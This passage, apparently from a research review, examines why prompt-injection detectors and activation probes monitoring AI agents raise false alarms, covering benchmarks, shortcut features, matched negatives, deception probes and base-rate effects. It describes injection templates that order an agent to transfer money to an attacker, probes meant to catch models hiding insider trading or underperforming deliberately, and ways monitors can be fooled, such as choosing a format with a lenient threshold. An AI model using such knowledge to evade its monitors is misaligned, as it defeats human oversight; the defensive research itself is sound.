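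A more serious concern is that the detector may have learned to recognise prompts like those in NotInject instead of learning to judge trigger words in context. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the added prompts and NotInject, following the same instructions and using one to three listed words in each prompt. On PINT's hard benign prompts, which other people compiled, the same training reduced the FPR only from 12.1% to 8.9%.

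Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, found a more extreme version of this. Their text classifier, trained on two collections of injections, flagged 65.2% of NotInject. After they added NotInject examples to its training data, it flagged 0.6%. The added examples and the test prompts came from the same small set, so the second figure is weak evidence of how the classifier would treat harmless emails in general. The change also lowered F1 on one of the two injection collections from 0.770 to 0.730.

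NotInject mainly tests for bias against particular words, because GPT-4o-mini wrote every prompt to contain them. A detector that wrongly flags text for its subject or format could still pass. Li and Liu themselves warn that the set may understate false alarms in fields such as healthcare and finance. *CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) tested detectors on examples tailored to particular applications and also found many false alarms, as well as many missed attacks.

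### Harmless prompts from public collections

Shire and Kim's PIDS-Bench includes prompts that were not written to fool a detector. Its hard benign set has 1,472 prompts, and 872 of them come from three public collections. Of these, 664 come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Shire and Kim selected prompts on topics such as security, system prompts and instructions, without checking whether any detector flagged them.

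The researchers wrote the other 600 prompts for the test, in eight groups of 75. These include lessons on security, analyses of attacks, technical documentation and harmless role-play. To check the labels, two project members independently reviewed a sample of 200 prompts from the full set and agreed on whether the prompt was harmless in 199 cases. The second reviewer did not see the first one's labels or any detector's results. Mislabelled attacks are therefore unlikely to explain false positive rates of 30% or more.

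Shire and Kim tested seven detectors, including three they trained themselves on 27,093 examples. The simplest of these three uses TF-IDF to count words and two-word phrases, giving rarer ones more weight, and logistic regression to add up the weighted counts into a score. The other two are fine-tuned BERT-type models, DistilBERT and the larger DeBERTa-v3. Shire and Kim also tested two ready-made injection detectors and two detectors with a different or broader purpose, Prompt Guard 2 and a small version of Llama Guard 3.

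Their main measure on ordinary data is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which can also be written as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of attacks the detector flags, FP is the number of harmless inputs it flags, and FN is the number of attacks it misses. Harmless inputs affect F1 only through FP, so F1 can be high if the harmless inputs in the test are easy to classify. Shire and Kim's ordinary test set contains 1,848 harmless prompts, and DeBERTa-v3 flagged 23 of them, or about 1.2%. The results on the hard benign prompts were very different. All the figures below are for a threshold of 0.5 or the detector's default.

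| Detector | F1, ordinary test | FPR, public prompts | FPR, written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 (trained by Shire and Kim) | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT (trained by Shire and Kim) | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| TF-IDF (trained by Shire and Kim) | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| Deepset | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (small) | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |
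| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |

The F1 scores of the first three detectors are not comparable with the rest, because only those three were trained on data from the same sources as the test. Prompt Guard 2's focus on explicit jailbreaks may also explain some of the attacks it missed.

These are stress-test rates and do not estimate how often a detector raises false alarms in ordinary traffic. An operator would need to know what share of harmless traffic resembles the stress test. If that share is s, the overall rate for DeBERTa-v3 would be roughly

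FPR = s × 31.4% + (1 − s) × 1.2%

With s at 1%, this gives about 1.5%. At a company that trains security staff, where half of all harmless prompts might be of this kind, it gives about 16%. Both values of s are invented, and Shire and Kim do not estimate the share for any real application. (What a given rate costs depends on how rare attacks are, which a later section covers.)

Shire and Kim conclude that the detectors most specialised in injections raise the most false alarms, and suggest injection-specific training is the reason. The averages support this, but ProtectAI's detector, which specialises in injections, flagged 8.3% of the public prompts, fewer than either of the detectors built for a different purpose. A developer's choice of training data may affect false alarms as much as the decision to specialise.

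### Moving the threshold

If high false positive rates (FPRs) were only due to a threshold that was too low, raising it would fix them easily. Shire and Kim tested this by training DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3 five times each, with different random seeds, and moving the threshold from 0 to 1 in every run. At each setting they recorded F1 on the ordinary test and the FPR on the public prompts. They did the same for the TF-IDF detector, which came out identical in all five runs.

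The target was a setting with an F1 of at least 0.95 and an FPR of at most 0.10, but no run of any detector had one. Among settings that met the F1 requirement, the lowest FPR averaged 0.226 for DeBERTa-v3 and 0.277 for DistilBERT, and was 0.241 for TF-IDF. Individual runs varied a good deal. DistilBERT's ranged from 0.123, not far from the 0.10 limit, to 0.388.

In one run of DeBERTa-v3, 62.8% of the hard benign prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more, with very few borderline scores in between. To prevent false alarms on the high-scoring group, an operator would have to raise the threshold so far that many attacks would also get through. Rescaling the scores into better probability estimates does not help either, because it leaves the prompts in the same order.

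The result depends on how many attacks the operator is willing to miss. An F1 of 0.95 requires a recall of at least 90%, even with perfect precision. Shire and Kim also tried dropping the F1 requirement and choosing the threshold using the hard benign labels, which no operator could do in practice. DistilBERT could then cut its FPR on the full hard benign set to 5%, but it caught only 78.9% of the ordinary test attacks. An operator who can tolerate missing about a fifth of attacks might therefore find a suitable threshold, but would need labelled hard benign prompts to do so.

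For each run, Shire and Kim chose the threshold with the highest F1 on a separate validation set, but this usual method gave little guidance.

| Detector | Chosen thresholds, five runs | Mean FPR, public prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.010, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444, 0.904 | 32.8% |
| DistilBERT | 0.112, 0.252, 0.382, 0.610, 0.664 | 47.1% |
| TF-IDF | 0.518 every time | 45.1% |

The best thresholds for DeBERTa-v3 spanned most of the possible range across five runs, even though the runs had almost the same F1. Few validation prompts had middling scores, so changing the threshold hardly affected F1, and small chance differences in training determined which threshold gave the highest F1. An operator would therefore have no good reason to expect the best threshold from one run to be the best for another.

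### What sets off the false alarms?

Shire and Kim think that the detectors rely on words and structures that accompany injections in the training data but also appear in legitimate writing about security. The best evidence comes from the TF-IDF detector, because its weights are readable. Apart from very common words such as "and" and "the", the words that raised its score most included "tool", "internal", "disregard", "system" and "guidelines". Terms for overriding instructions appeared in 22.7% of the public prompts, and terms for systems, tools or context in 39.2%. The detector scored a request to explain why an injection phrase is risky at 0.717, and a request for help writing an attack-resistant system prompt at 0.850.

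Shire and Kim found further evidence for this with a crude keyword filter, which flagged any prompt that matched a list of patterns for typical attack phrases. It caught 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 22.9% of the hard benign prompts. These phrases are evidently more common in discussions of attacks than in the attacks in this dataset.

Format also affects how often harmless text is flagged. Some public prompts contain explicit instructions, such as telling the chatbot to act as a certain character or to run a script. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59.1% of these and 24.7% of the rest. The researchers also reformatted 333 hard benign prompts in three ways. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 91.8% when they added a prefix that looked like a system prompt, 79.6% when they padded the prompts with other text, and 71.9% when they wrapped them in JSON, a common data format. Without reformatting, it had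 flagged 38.3% of the full hard benign set. Agents often receive harmless material in JSON, so this may be a practical problem, although Shire and Kim don't know how common such formats are in real traffic.

Text that has nothing to do with prompts or security can also set off a detector. DistilBERT flagged 25.4% of 250 legal texts, compared with 0.2% of 250 medical texts and 1.0% of 250 financial ones. The legal texts came from a collection of European Court of Human Rights cases, and the share DistilBERT flagged varied widely between runs. TF-IDF flagged 25.2% of the legal texts and none of the medical ones. Shire and Kim don't establish why, but legal writing is full of rules and orders, so it may share vocabulary with instructions.

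The source of a prompt also affected how often it was flagged. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 37.0% of prompts from LMSYS, 18.3% from OpenAssistant and 4.7% from Dolly. When Shire and Kim controlled for explicit instructions, the source still had an effect, though a smaller one than the instructions. The detectors had trained on harmless prompts derived from OpenAssistant and Dolly but on nothing from LMSYS. This looks like the pattern Fomin found with the Enron emails, where a probe raised many more false alarms on a collection it had not trained on.

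Another possible explanation, which Shire and Kim did not test, is that the detectors learned to treat GPT-4o-mini's tidy style as a sign of harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased every harmless prompt in their training data, whereas the LMSYS prompts in the test are exactly what people typed. Informal human writing might therefore look more suspicious to the detectors. The low false-alarm rates on medical and financial texts count against a general bias towards machine-written text, but those texts are more formal than chat messages. Paraphrasing the LMSYS prompts in the same way and scoring them again would be a simple test.

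The paper's explanation is still a hypothesis for the two neural detectors, as the paper acknowledges. Their errors are consistent with relying on the same words and formats as TF-IDF, but nobody has inspected them to see which features they use.

### Adding harmless examples

If the training data contain too few harmless prompts that resemble attacks, adding some should reduce false alarms. Shire and Kim added 419 such prompts and retrained DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3 five times each. The added prompts were similar in style to the 600 written test prompts, but none appeared in the test.

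| | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, written prompts | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa-v3, public prompts | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT, written prompts | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT, public prompts | 46.1% | 39.0% |

After retraining, false alarms almost disappeared on the written prompts but hardly changed on the public prompts. DistilBERT's false alarm rate on the public prompts fell by seven points, but results varied too much between the five runs to be sure the fall was real. F1 stayed the same on the ordinary test and fell slightly on specialised subjects such as medicine and law. A developer who tested the retrained detectors only on the written prompts would have concluded that the problem was solved.

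The similarity of the added examples to the test prompts probably matters more than their number. Shire and Kim repeated the experiment with 100, 200 and 300 examples, and the FPR on the public prompts showed no trend, although the same few hundred examples were more than enough for the written prompts. Several thousand might still help, since 419 examples are only about 1.5% of the training data.

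Li and Liu's results fit this account. Their added prompts removed nearly two thirds of the false alarms on NotInject, which shared an author and a construction method with those prompts, but only about a quarter of the false alarms on PINT's hard benign prompts. The smaller gain, 3.3 points, could be due to variation between training runs. Li and Liu don't report that variation, but Shire and Kim's DeBERTa-v3 detector, which has the same base model, varied by around 5 points between runs on their public prompts. Kholkar and Ahuja report more encouraging results from a detector trained on examples generated to fit particular applications. It raised far fewer false alarms and missed far fewer attacks on their own tests, and it did well on outside benchmarks.

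The most useful experiment, which Shire and Kim leave for later, is to add harmless prompts from public collections to the training data instead of purpose-written ones. If false alarms decreased even on public collections that had supplied no training examples, the detector would have learned something general about harmless text. If they decreased only on the collections that had supplied examples, every operator would need to gather harmless prompts from its own users. Shire and Kim also propose leaving out one source at a time during training, and setting different thresholds for different formats. They note that an attacker could exploit different thresholds by putting an injection in whichever format had the most lenient one.

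## Why do probes inside a model raise false alarms?

The text detectors in the last section often flagged harmless prompts for their words or format. Kale and Vishwanath found that linear probes trained in the usual way to monitor agents flag most harmless look-alikes, even though a language model's activations depend on context as well as on individual words.

### Training a probe to monitor an agent

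Kale and Vishwanath used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, an office workspace, the messaging service Slack and a travel-booking service. Each injection combines an attacker's task, such as sending money to a certain account, with wording from one of six templates. Some templates add only a short phrase like "TODO:". The formatted template, which was used for most of the tests, wraps the task in a block presented as coming from the user.

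The standard way to train a probe on such data has five steps:

1. Let an agent carry out many tasks in which it meets injections, and record every run.
2. Take each moment just before the agent acts. Label it 1 if the agent has just read a tool output with injected text in it, and 0 otherwise.
3. Run the language model over everything the agent has seen up to that moment. Save the activations at the last token before its reply, at every layer.
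4. For each layer, fit the weights w and the constant b so that σ(w · x + b) comes close to the labels.
5. Choose a layer using a fifth of the training data, set aside for this. Many layers score almost equally well, so take the one nearest the middle of the model among the near-ties.

The standard method's weak point is that it takes all its harmless examples from attacked runs, either before the injection arrives or after the agent has moved on to an ordinary tool output. These examples therefore differ from the attacks in how far the conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read, as well as in the injection.

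The activations carry information about all of these things, and step 4 rewards any combination of them that separates the labels. A probe can even have more shortcuts than a text filter. For example, it can use how far the conversation has progressed, which is unavailable to a filter that receives only the latest tool output.

### Passing the test without a model

To test how well a classifier could do with such cues alone, Kale and Vishwanath fitted a logistic regression to seven numbers unrelated to the content of the text. Four give the position in the conversation: the step number, the number of messages, the number of tool outputs, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the whole prompt, the latest tool output, and all the tool outputs combined.

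On the standard test, this regression reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The probes reached 0.97 to 1.00. With only the four position numbers, the regression reached 0.80 to 0.86. A score of 0.97 on this test is therefore not evidence that a probe detects injections, though it also doesn't prove that the probe relies on position and length. Those cues work in AgentDojo because its injections arrive at predictable moments and usually add text, which may not be true of real traffic.

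*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) found the same weakness in an agent that reads web pages as screenshots. Four numbers describing the step and the prompt length were enough to identify text injections perfectly, while a probe on 107,520 activations scored 0.705 and 0.771. The perfect score was partly an artefact, because one of the four numbers was the difference in length between a prompt and its clean version, which is zero for every clean prompt.

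Their test with injections displayed as banners is more informative. The probe separated screens with malicious banners from clean screens with an AUROC of 0.998, and scored the same when the researchers replaced the wording with gibberish. It distinguished malicious banners from gibberish ones only about as well as guessing (AUROC 0.489). It ranked malicious banners above harmless commands more often than not (AUROC 0.718), so the wording may have had some influence. These results come from one model and 20 test runs.

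### Clean twins, look-alikes and harmless instructions

Kale and Vishwanath built a stricter test by keeping the task the same and changing what the agent reads at the moment of an attack. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The table shows how the probe should respond to different versions of what the agent reads.

| Test case | What the agent has just read | Should the probe flag it? |
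|---|---|---|
| Real attack | The bill, with a block signed in the user's name that orders a transfer to the attacker | Yes |
| Plain-text attack | The bill, with the same order but no block around it | Yes |
| Clean twin | The bill as it appears in a run without an injection | No |
| Harmless look-alike | The bill, with the same signed block around a notice that a planning review has moved to Friday | No |
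| Harmless instruction | The bill, with a sentence for a human reader: "Please bring your laptop to Thursday's workshop." | No |

The researchers trained probes on six open models with roughly 8 to 31 billion parameters. In applications that had supplied training data, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of clean twins, 98% of look-alikes and 90% of harmless instructions at the default threshold of 0.5. The probes still ranked real attacks above their clean twins fairly reliably, with a median AUROC of 0.87. They had evidently learned something about injections, but gave too much weight to features that accompany them.

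Suppose, as an invented example, that the activations contain three cues, each either 0 or 1: the moment in the conversation, the formatting and the attacker's request. In the training data, all three are 1 in every attack and 0 in every harmless example. If the probe's weights for the cues start out equal, they stay equal, because each training step changes them by the same amount. With weights of 8/3 and a bias of b = −4, an attack scores 0.98 and an ordinary moment 0.02. A look-alike with the right moment and formatting but no malicious request scores 0.79. A clean twin, which shares only the moment, scores 0.21.

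The real probes also flagged most twins, so whatever twins share with attacks must affect the probes more than it does in this example. Kale and Vishwanath attribute these false alarms to position in the conversation. The documents may also matter, because the standard data contain no clean runs, so some files may appear in a probe's training data only with an injection in them. One sign of this is that a simple word-counting classifier that read only the latest tool output, and so had no information about position, still flagged 51% of twins in familiar applications. But the standard probes also flagged 70% of twins in applications whose documents were not in their training data, so the documents can't fully explain the false alarms.

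### Adding matched negatives

The obvious remedy is to add such cases to the training data as matched negatives. For every attack in the formatted template, Kale and Vishwanath added its clean twin and a look-alike, both labelled harmless. They also added the other moments of the clean runs, and plain-text attacks labelled as attacks, so that formatting alone would not predict the label. These additions were small relative to the at least 12,000 harmless moments already in each model's training set, which gained about 450 to 580 look-alikes and only 111 to 139 distinct twins.

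The researchers also changed the fitting method to logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. They tested that change separately, so we can see how much the data contributed. The figures are medians over the six models, in familiar applications and at the default threshold.

| | Standard probe | New fitting method, standard data | New fitting method, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
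| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 90% | 81% | 33% |
| Plain-text attacks flagged | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| AUROC, attack against its twin | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

False alarms on twins fell by 63 points, and the fitting method accounts for 21 of them. It accounts for hardly any of the fall on look-alikes, so most of the improvement came from the data. All three probes had an AUROC near 1.00 on the standard test, so that test could not have revealed the differences between them.

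Adding one part of the data at a time shows which shortcut each part removes. All of these probes use the new fitting method and the same layer, so the first row differs slightly from the figures above.

| Training data | Twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard data | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| + clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| + as many clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 80% |
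| + look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| + plain-text attacks | 64% | 96% | 87% |
| + clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Clean twins mainly removed the shortcut based on the moment in the conversation, while look-alikes mainly removed the one based on formatting. The same amount of clean data from other points in the conversation helped much less than twins. Collecting more harmless traffic may therefore be a poor substitute for harmless examples that match the attacks.

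The 11% false-alarm rate on look-alikes probably understates the rate on other harmless text. The training and test look-alikes contained different notices, but the notices came from one pool and sat in the same block. When the researchers put the test notices into two other attack templates, the probe trained with matched negatives flagged 49% of them, while a probe fitted the same way on standard data flagged 92%. Shire and Kim found a more extreme version of this problem, as their added prompts removed false alarms only on prompts of the same style. The result for harmless instructions is more encouraging, because none of the probes had trained on any.

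The same data also improved the word-counting classifier, which then flagged 4% of look-alikes instead of 81%. In familiar applications it separated attacks from twins at least as well as the probe did, but it caught fewer plain-text attacks (85% compared with 96%). Some of this success may come from another shortcut, because AgentDojo reuses the same attacker accounts within an application and a detector can recognise an account number it has seen before.

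### The cost in new applications

A company that buys a probe may use it in an application the probe wasn't trained on. Kale and Vishwanath simulated this by training probes on two of the four applications and testing them on the other two, for all six pairs. False alarms stayed low for probes trained with matched negatives, which flagged a median of 6% of clean twins and 10% of look-alikes, while the standard probes flagged 70% and 94%.

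But the probes also missed more attacks. At the default threshold, they flagged 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probes. The look-alikes seem to be the main cause. Adding only look-alikes to the standard data cut the share of plain-text attacks flagged from 87% to 60%, while adding only twins cut it to 76%. Training on three applications instead of two made little difference to how well the probes ranked attacks above their twins.

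Part of this loss comes from the threshold. In new applications, the probes with matched negatives gave lower scores to everything, but they ranked plain-text attacks above their clean twins more reliably than the standard probes did (AUROC 0.85 compared with 0.78), so a lower threshold would recover some of the missed attacks. The benefit depends on the language model. With each threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, matched negatives raised the share of formatted attacks caught from 30% to 82% on Gemma-4-31B, but lowered it from 62% to 58% on Nemotron-3-Nano-30B.

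Kale and Vishwanath also tested thresholds that flag 1% of normal tool outputs, and measured how many successful attacks the probes caught, meaning attacks in which the agent carried out the attacker's task. With a threshold based on the training applications, probes with matched negatives and standard probes caught about the same share in new applications (82% and 80%). With a threshold based on the new application's own traffic, the standard probes caught more, 87% compared with 74%.

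A threshold this strict is higher than the scores of most clean twins, so the position shortcut does little harm. The strict threshold offers less protection against look-alikes. With the threshold from the training applications, the standard probes still flagged 52% of look-alikes in new applications, compared with 12% for the probes with matched negatives. Matched negatives are therefore most useful to operators who use the default threshold, or whose agents read a lot of harmless text that resembles injections.

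### Honest answers that look deceptive

Probes that look for deception by the language model itself have a similar problem with their training labels. Several later studies build on a probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe its training in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The developer writes the same factual statement as the model's response twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to predict which instruction came first. The developer withholds the last five tokens of the statement from the probe so that it cannot simply detect whether the completed fact is true.

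The probe achieved an AUROC above 0.96 on tests in which a model hid insider trading or deliberately underperformed. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that it also fired on honest answers in conversations related to deception. This may be because the training statements are identical in both classes and only one of the two instructions mentions deception, so the topic of deception predicts the label as well as an intention to deceive does. Natarajan and colleagues cite later work in which probes of this type flagged fiction and role-play.

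The label itself is only a stand-in for lying. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often the two agree when both instructions are equally common:

agreement = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest is the share of answers in which the model lies when told to be honest, and d_deceptive is the share in which it lies when told to deceive. If a model never lies when told to be honest, and lies 60% of the time when told to deceive, the label matches whether the model lied in 80% of cases. The other 20% are truthful answers labelled as deceptive.

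*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested four sizes of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on factual questions with instructions to answer honestly or falsely. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, gave the correct answer to about 38% of the questions it was told to answer falsely, judging by whether the correct answer appeared in its response. The probe separated these correct answers from honest ones almost as well as it separated actual falsehoods from honest ones (AUROC 0.998 compared with 1.000), because it was detecting the instruction. That could be useful to someone who wants to know whether a model is operating under deceptive instructions, but for someone looking for lies, these are false alarms.

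von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, identified another shortcut: whether the model is following instructions. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers supplied a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes they tested scored below 0.4 on such pairs, which means they usually rated the true answer as the less honest one. The exception was a probe that gave reversed rankings on other tests.

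### Do varied styles fix the problem?

Kumar also tested whether the probes still worked when the models changed style. The models answered the questions honestly or falsely in eight styles, such as those of a pirate, a small child and a formal academic. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on the original test. Across the eight styles, their average AUROC fell to 0.652 for the smallest model, 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.609 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the largest. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite more of the surface cues the probes rely on.

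Kumar then trained new probes on the original data plus answers in four of the styles, and tested them on the other four. Average AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. Kumar concludes that the original probes failed because their training data were too narrow, and calls the collapse of the largest model's probe "entirely a training-distribution artifact".

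The results don't fully support that conclusion. In the second experiment, Kumar also trained probes without any style data, and these did far better than those in the first experiment.

| Mean AUROC on the four unseen styles | 4 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, first experiment | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Original data, second experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Original data plus four styles, second experiment | 0.979 | 0.983 |

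For the largest model, AUROC rose by 0.498 in total, and 0.436 of that came without any style data in the probe's training set. Kumar attributes that part to reading the activations at layer 34 instead of layer 27 in the second experiment. The original test would have been little help in choosing between the two layers, because nearly every layer beyond the first third of the model scored above 0.996 on it. If Kumar used the varied styles to pick layer 34, they were useful for choosing a layer, but that doesn't show that a probe needs to be trained on them.

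The style data raised AUROC by about 0.06 on average, and by more on the hardest style. For the largest model, AUROC on sarcastic answers rose from 0.793 to 0.932. But Kumar reports only AUROC for the styles, not false positive rates. The improved probes may still be detecting the instruction, only more robustly, which Kumar considers the likelier explanation.

Natarajan and colleagues offer some evidence on which kind of variety matters. They trained 2,000 probes on a 9-billion-parameter model, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. Adding more facts with the same pair of instructions would probably do little. (They also propose matching separate probes to types of deception, which a later section takes up.)

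Yoo and Skapars (2026) show in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* that even narrow training data can contain the information needed for a better probe. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on reports about insider trading, where it had an AUROC of 0.706. They then split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the training examples vary most, and searched for a small set that worked on the new task. A probe restricted to about 15 components, still trained only on the role-play data, reached roughly 0.93. The same method raised AUROC for detecting deliberate underperformance from 0.606 to about 0.83.

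The search used labelled examples from the new task, which an operator facing an unknown form of deception would not have. When a language model instead chose the components from descriptions of the training examples, AUROC reached 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on underperformance. These results come from one small model and one training set. They are compatible with a weaker form of Kumar's explanation, in which the narrow data contained the useful signal but also contained shortcuts that fitted the labels equally well, so nothing in training favoured the signal.

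A probe is less likely to rely on a shortcut when its training data break the link between the shortcut and the label. von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on true and false statements, and added questions in which the system prompt ordered the model to answer wrongly. They labelled each answer by whether it was correct, so the true answers were the ones that disobeyed the prompt. These examples serve the same purpose as matched negatives.

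The researchers tested the probe on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. When true and false answers both followed the same character's prompt, the probe had an AUROC of 0.976 on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.438 for the probe trained on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' honest and dishonest instructions.

Other shortcuts may remain after the known ones are removed. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe that works by asking the model "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for particular shortcuts. But it scored 0.171 on the role-play test, so some other cue must have caused its errors.

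A probe can also raise more false alarms if the developer updates the language model after the probe is trained, because the same text then produces different activations. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that updates changed the false positive rate of probes whose weights and threshold stayed fixed. AUROC changed little, so checking it missed most of the damaging updates. Estimating the false positive rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts, at the threshold in use, caught most of them.

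## What do false alarms cost when attacks are rare?

Harmless look-alikes made up much, and sometimes all, of the test data in the last two sections. Real traffic is mostly ordinary harmless inputs, so even a detector with a low false positive rate can raise far more false alarms than true ones. How many more depends on the base rate, which an operator can't control and often doesn't know.

### From error rates to alarms

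Suppose that a share p of all inputs are attacks, and that a detector has recall r and false positive rate f. Out of N inputs, it flags prN attacks and (1 − p)fN harmless inputs. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Take 1,000,000 inputs, of which 0.1% are attacks (an invented base rate), and a detector with 95% recall.

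| FPR | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |

At a 1% false positive rate, more than nine in ten alarms are false. Better recall would hardly help, since a detector that caught all 1,000 attacks would still have a precision of only 9.1%. For at least half the alarms to be true, the false positive rate f must be no higher than pr / (1 − p), where p is the base rate and r is the recall. When attacks are rare, this limit is close to pr, and here it is about 0.095%. With a 1% false positive rate, the same detector's precision would be 49% if attacks made up 1% of inputs, and 0.9% if they made up 0.01%.

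Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this formula to computer networks. The fallacy is judging an alarm by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is. He imagined a small site whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, give a base rate of 0.002%. At that rate, even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering its recall to 70% would reduce precision only to about 58%, but raising its false positive rate to 0.1% instead would reduce precision to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. He expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would write more records, while attacks were unlikely to increase at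 the same pace.

### Testing at very low false positive rates

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, judge prompt-injection detectors at false positive rates of 1% and below for the same reason. They wanted a detector that a model provider such as OpenAI could run on everything people send to its models. Much of that traffic is ordinary chat, and the researchers count all of it as free of injections, because users are unlikely to attack themselves. (Jailbreaks are outside the scope of their test.)

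Their detector, also called PromptShield, is a fine-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They trained it on 20,000 examples, then tested it and several existing detectors, including the first Prompt Guard, on about 24,000 examples from other datasets. The FPR and recall figures below are theirs. The last three columns apply the formula to a million inputs with the same invented base rate of 0.1%.

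| Detector | FPR | Recall | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, default threshold | 2.91% | 22.8% | 228 | 29,071 | 0.8% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.1% | 9.4% | 94 | 999 | 8.6% |
| PromptShield | 1% | 94.8% | 948 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| PromptShield | 0.1% | 65.3% | 653 | 999 | 39.5% |
| PromptShield | 0.05% | 47.5% | 475 | 500 | 48.7% |

Jacob and colleagues doubt that any provider would want a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use, as Prompt Guard does at its default threshold. PromptShield is much better, but an operator who wanted about half of its alarms to be correct would have to let more than half of the attacks through.

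The test probably overstates PromptShield's performance. The researchers set each threshold using the test data, which they later regretted because an operator has no such data. They also built many of the training and test attacks from the same four templates, although they varied the wording. Results can change greatly on a different test. Meta reported that Prompt Guard caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, whereas Jacob and colleagues measured 12.8%, counting only inputs that it labelled as injections.

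Including chat examples in PromptShield's training data reduced false alarms on chat, but it also made the detector miss more attacks in inputs from applications. At a threshold that flagged 0.05% of harmless application inputs, a version trained without any chat examples caught 70.9% of attacks, compared with 53.7% for the full version. A developer who screens only one application's inputs, and never sees open-ended chat, might therefore do better with the narrower training set.

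### Blocking or checking again

In the worked example, a gateway with a 1% false positive rate would block about 10.5 harmless requests for each attack it stopped. At a 0.1% rate, it would block about one. The acceptable number depends on how much harm each attack would have done. An operator might accept thousands of blocked harmless requests per attack if the attacks could cause a catastrophe, but might not accept ten if they would only produce rude chatbot replies.

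Suppose flagged inputs go to a second detector with the same 95% recall and 1% false positive rate, and that its errors are independent of the first one's. It would confirm about 903 of the 950 true alarms in the example and about 100 of the 9,990 false ones. Precision would rise from 8.7% to 90%, but the system would miss 47 more attacks and run nearly 11,000 extra checks.

The two detectors' false alarms may not be independent. If both learned the same shortcut, a lecture on prompt injection might set off both. Combining different types of detector may help. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a fine-tuned guard model agreed less than those of two guard models, and that combining a probe with a guard model stopped more attacks than using either alone. However, they compared the scores on jailbreak attempts, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the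 detectors raise false alarms on the same harmless inputs.

In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier checks the agent's actions in two stages and blocks those it considers dangerous. gu-log (2026), a blog that relays Anthropic's figures, reports that on 10,000 real actions the false positive rate was 8.5% for the first stage and 0.4% for the full system. The second stage therefore cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms.

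An agent may take dozens of actions in one session, so even a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action can affect many sessions. If false alarms were independent, a session of 25 actions would have a 9.5% chance of at least one, and a session of 100 actions a 33% chance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, though some of those blocks were presumably correct. A block does less harm here than at a gateway, because the agent can usually find another way to do the task or ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

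### Do people start ignoring alarms?

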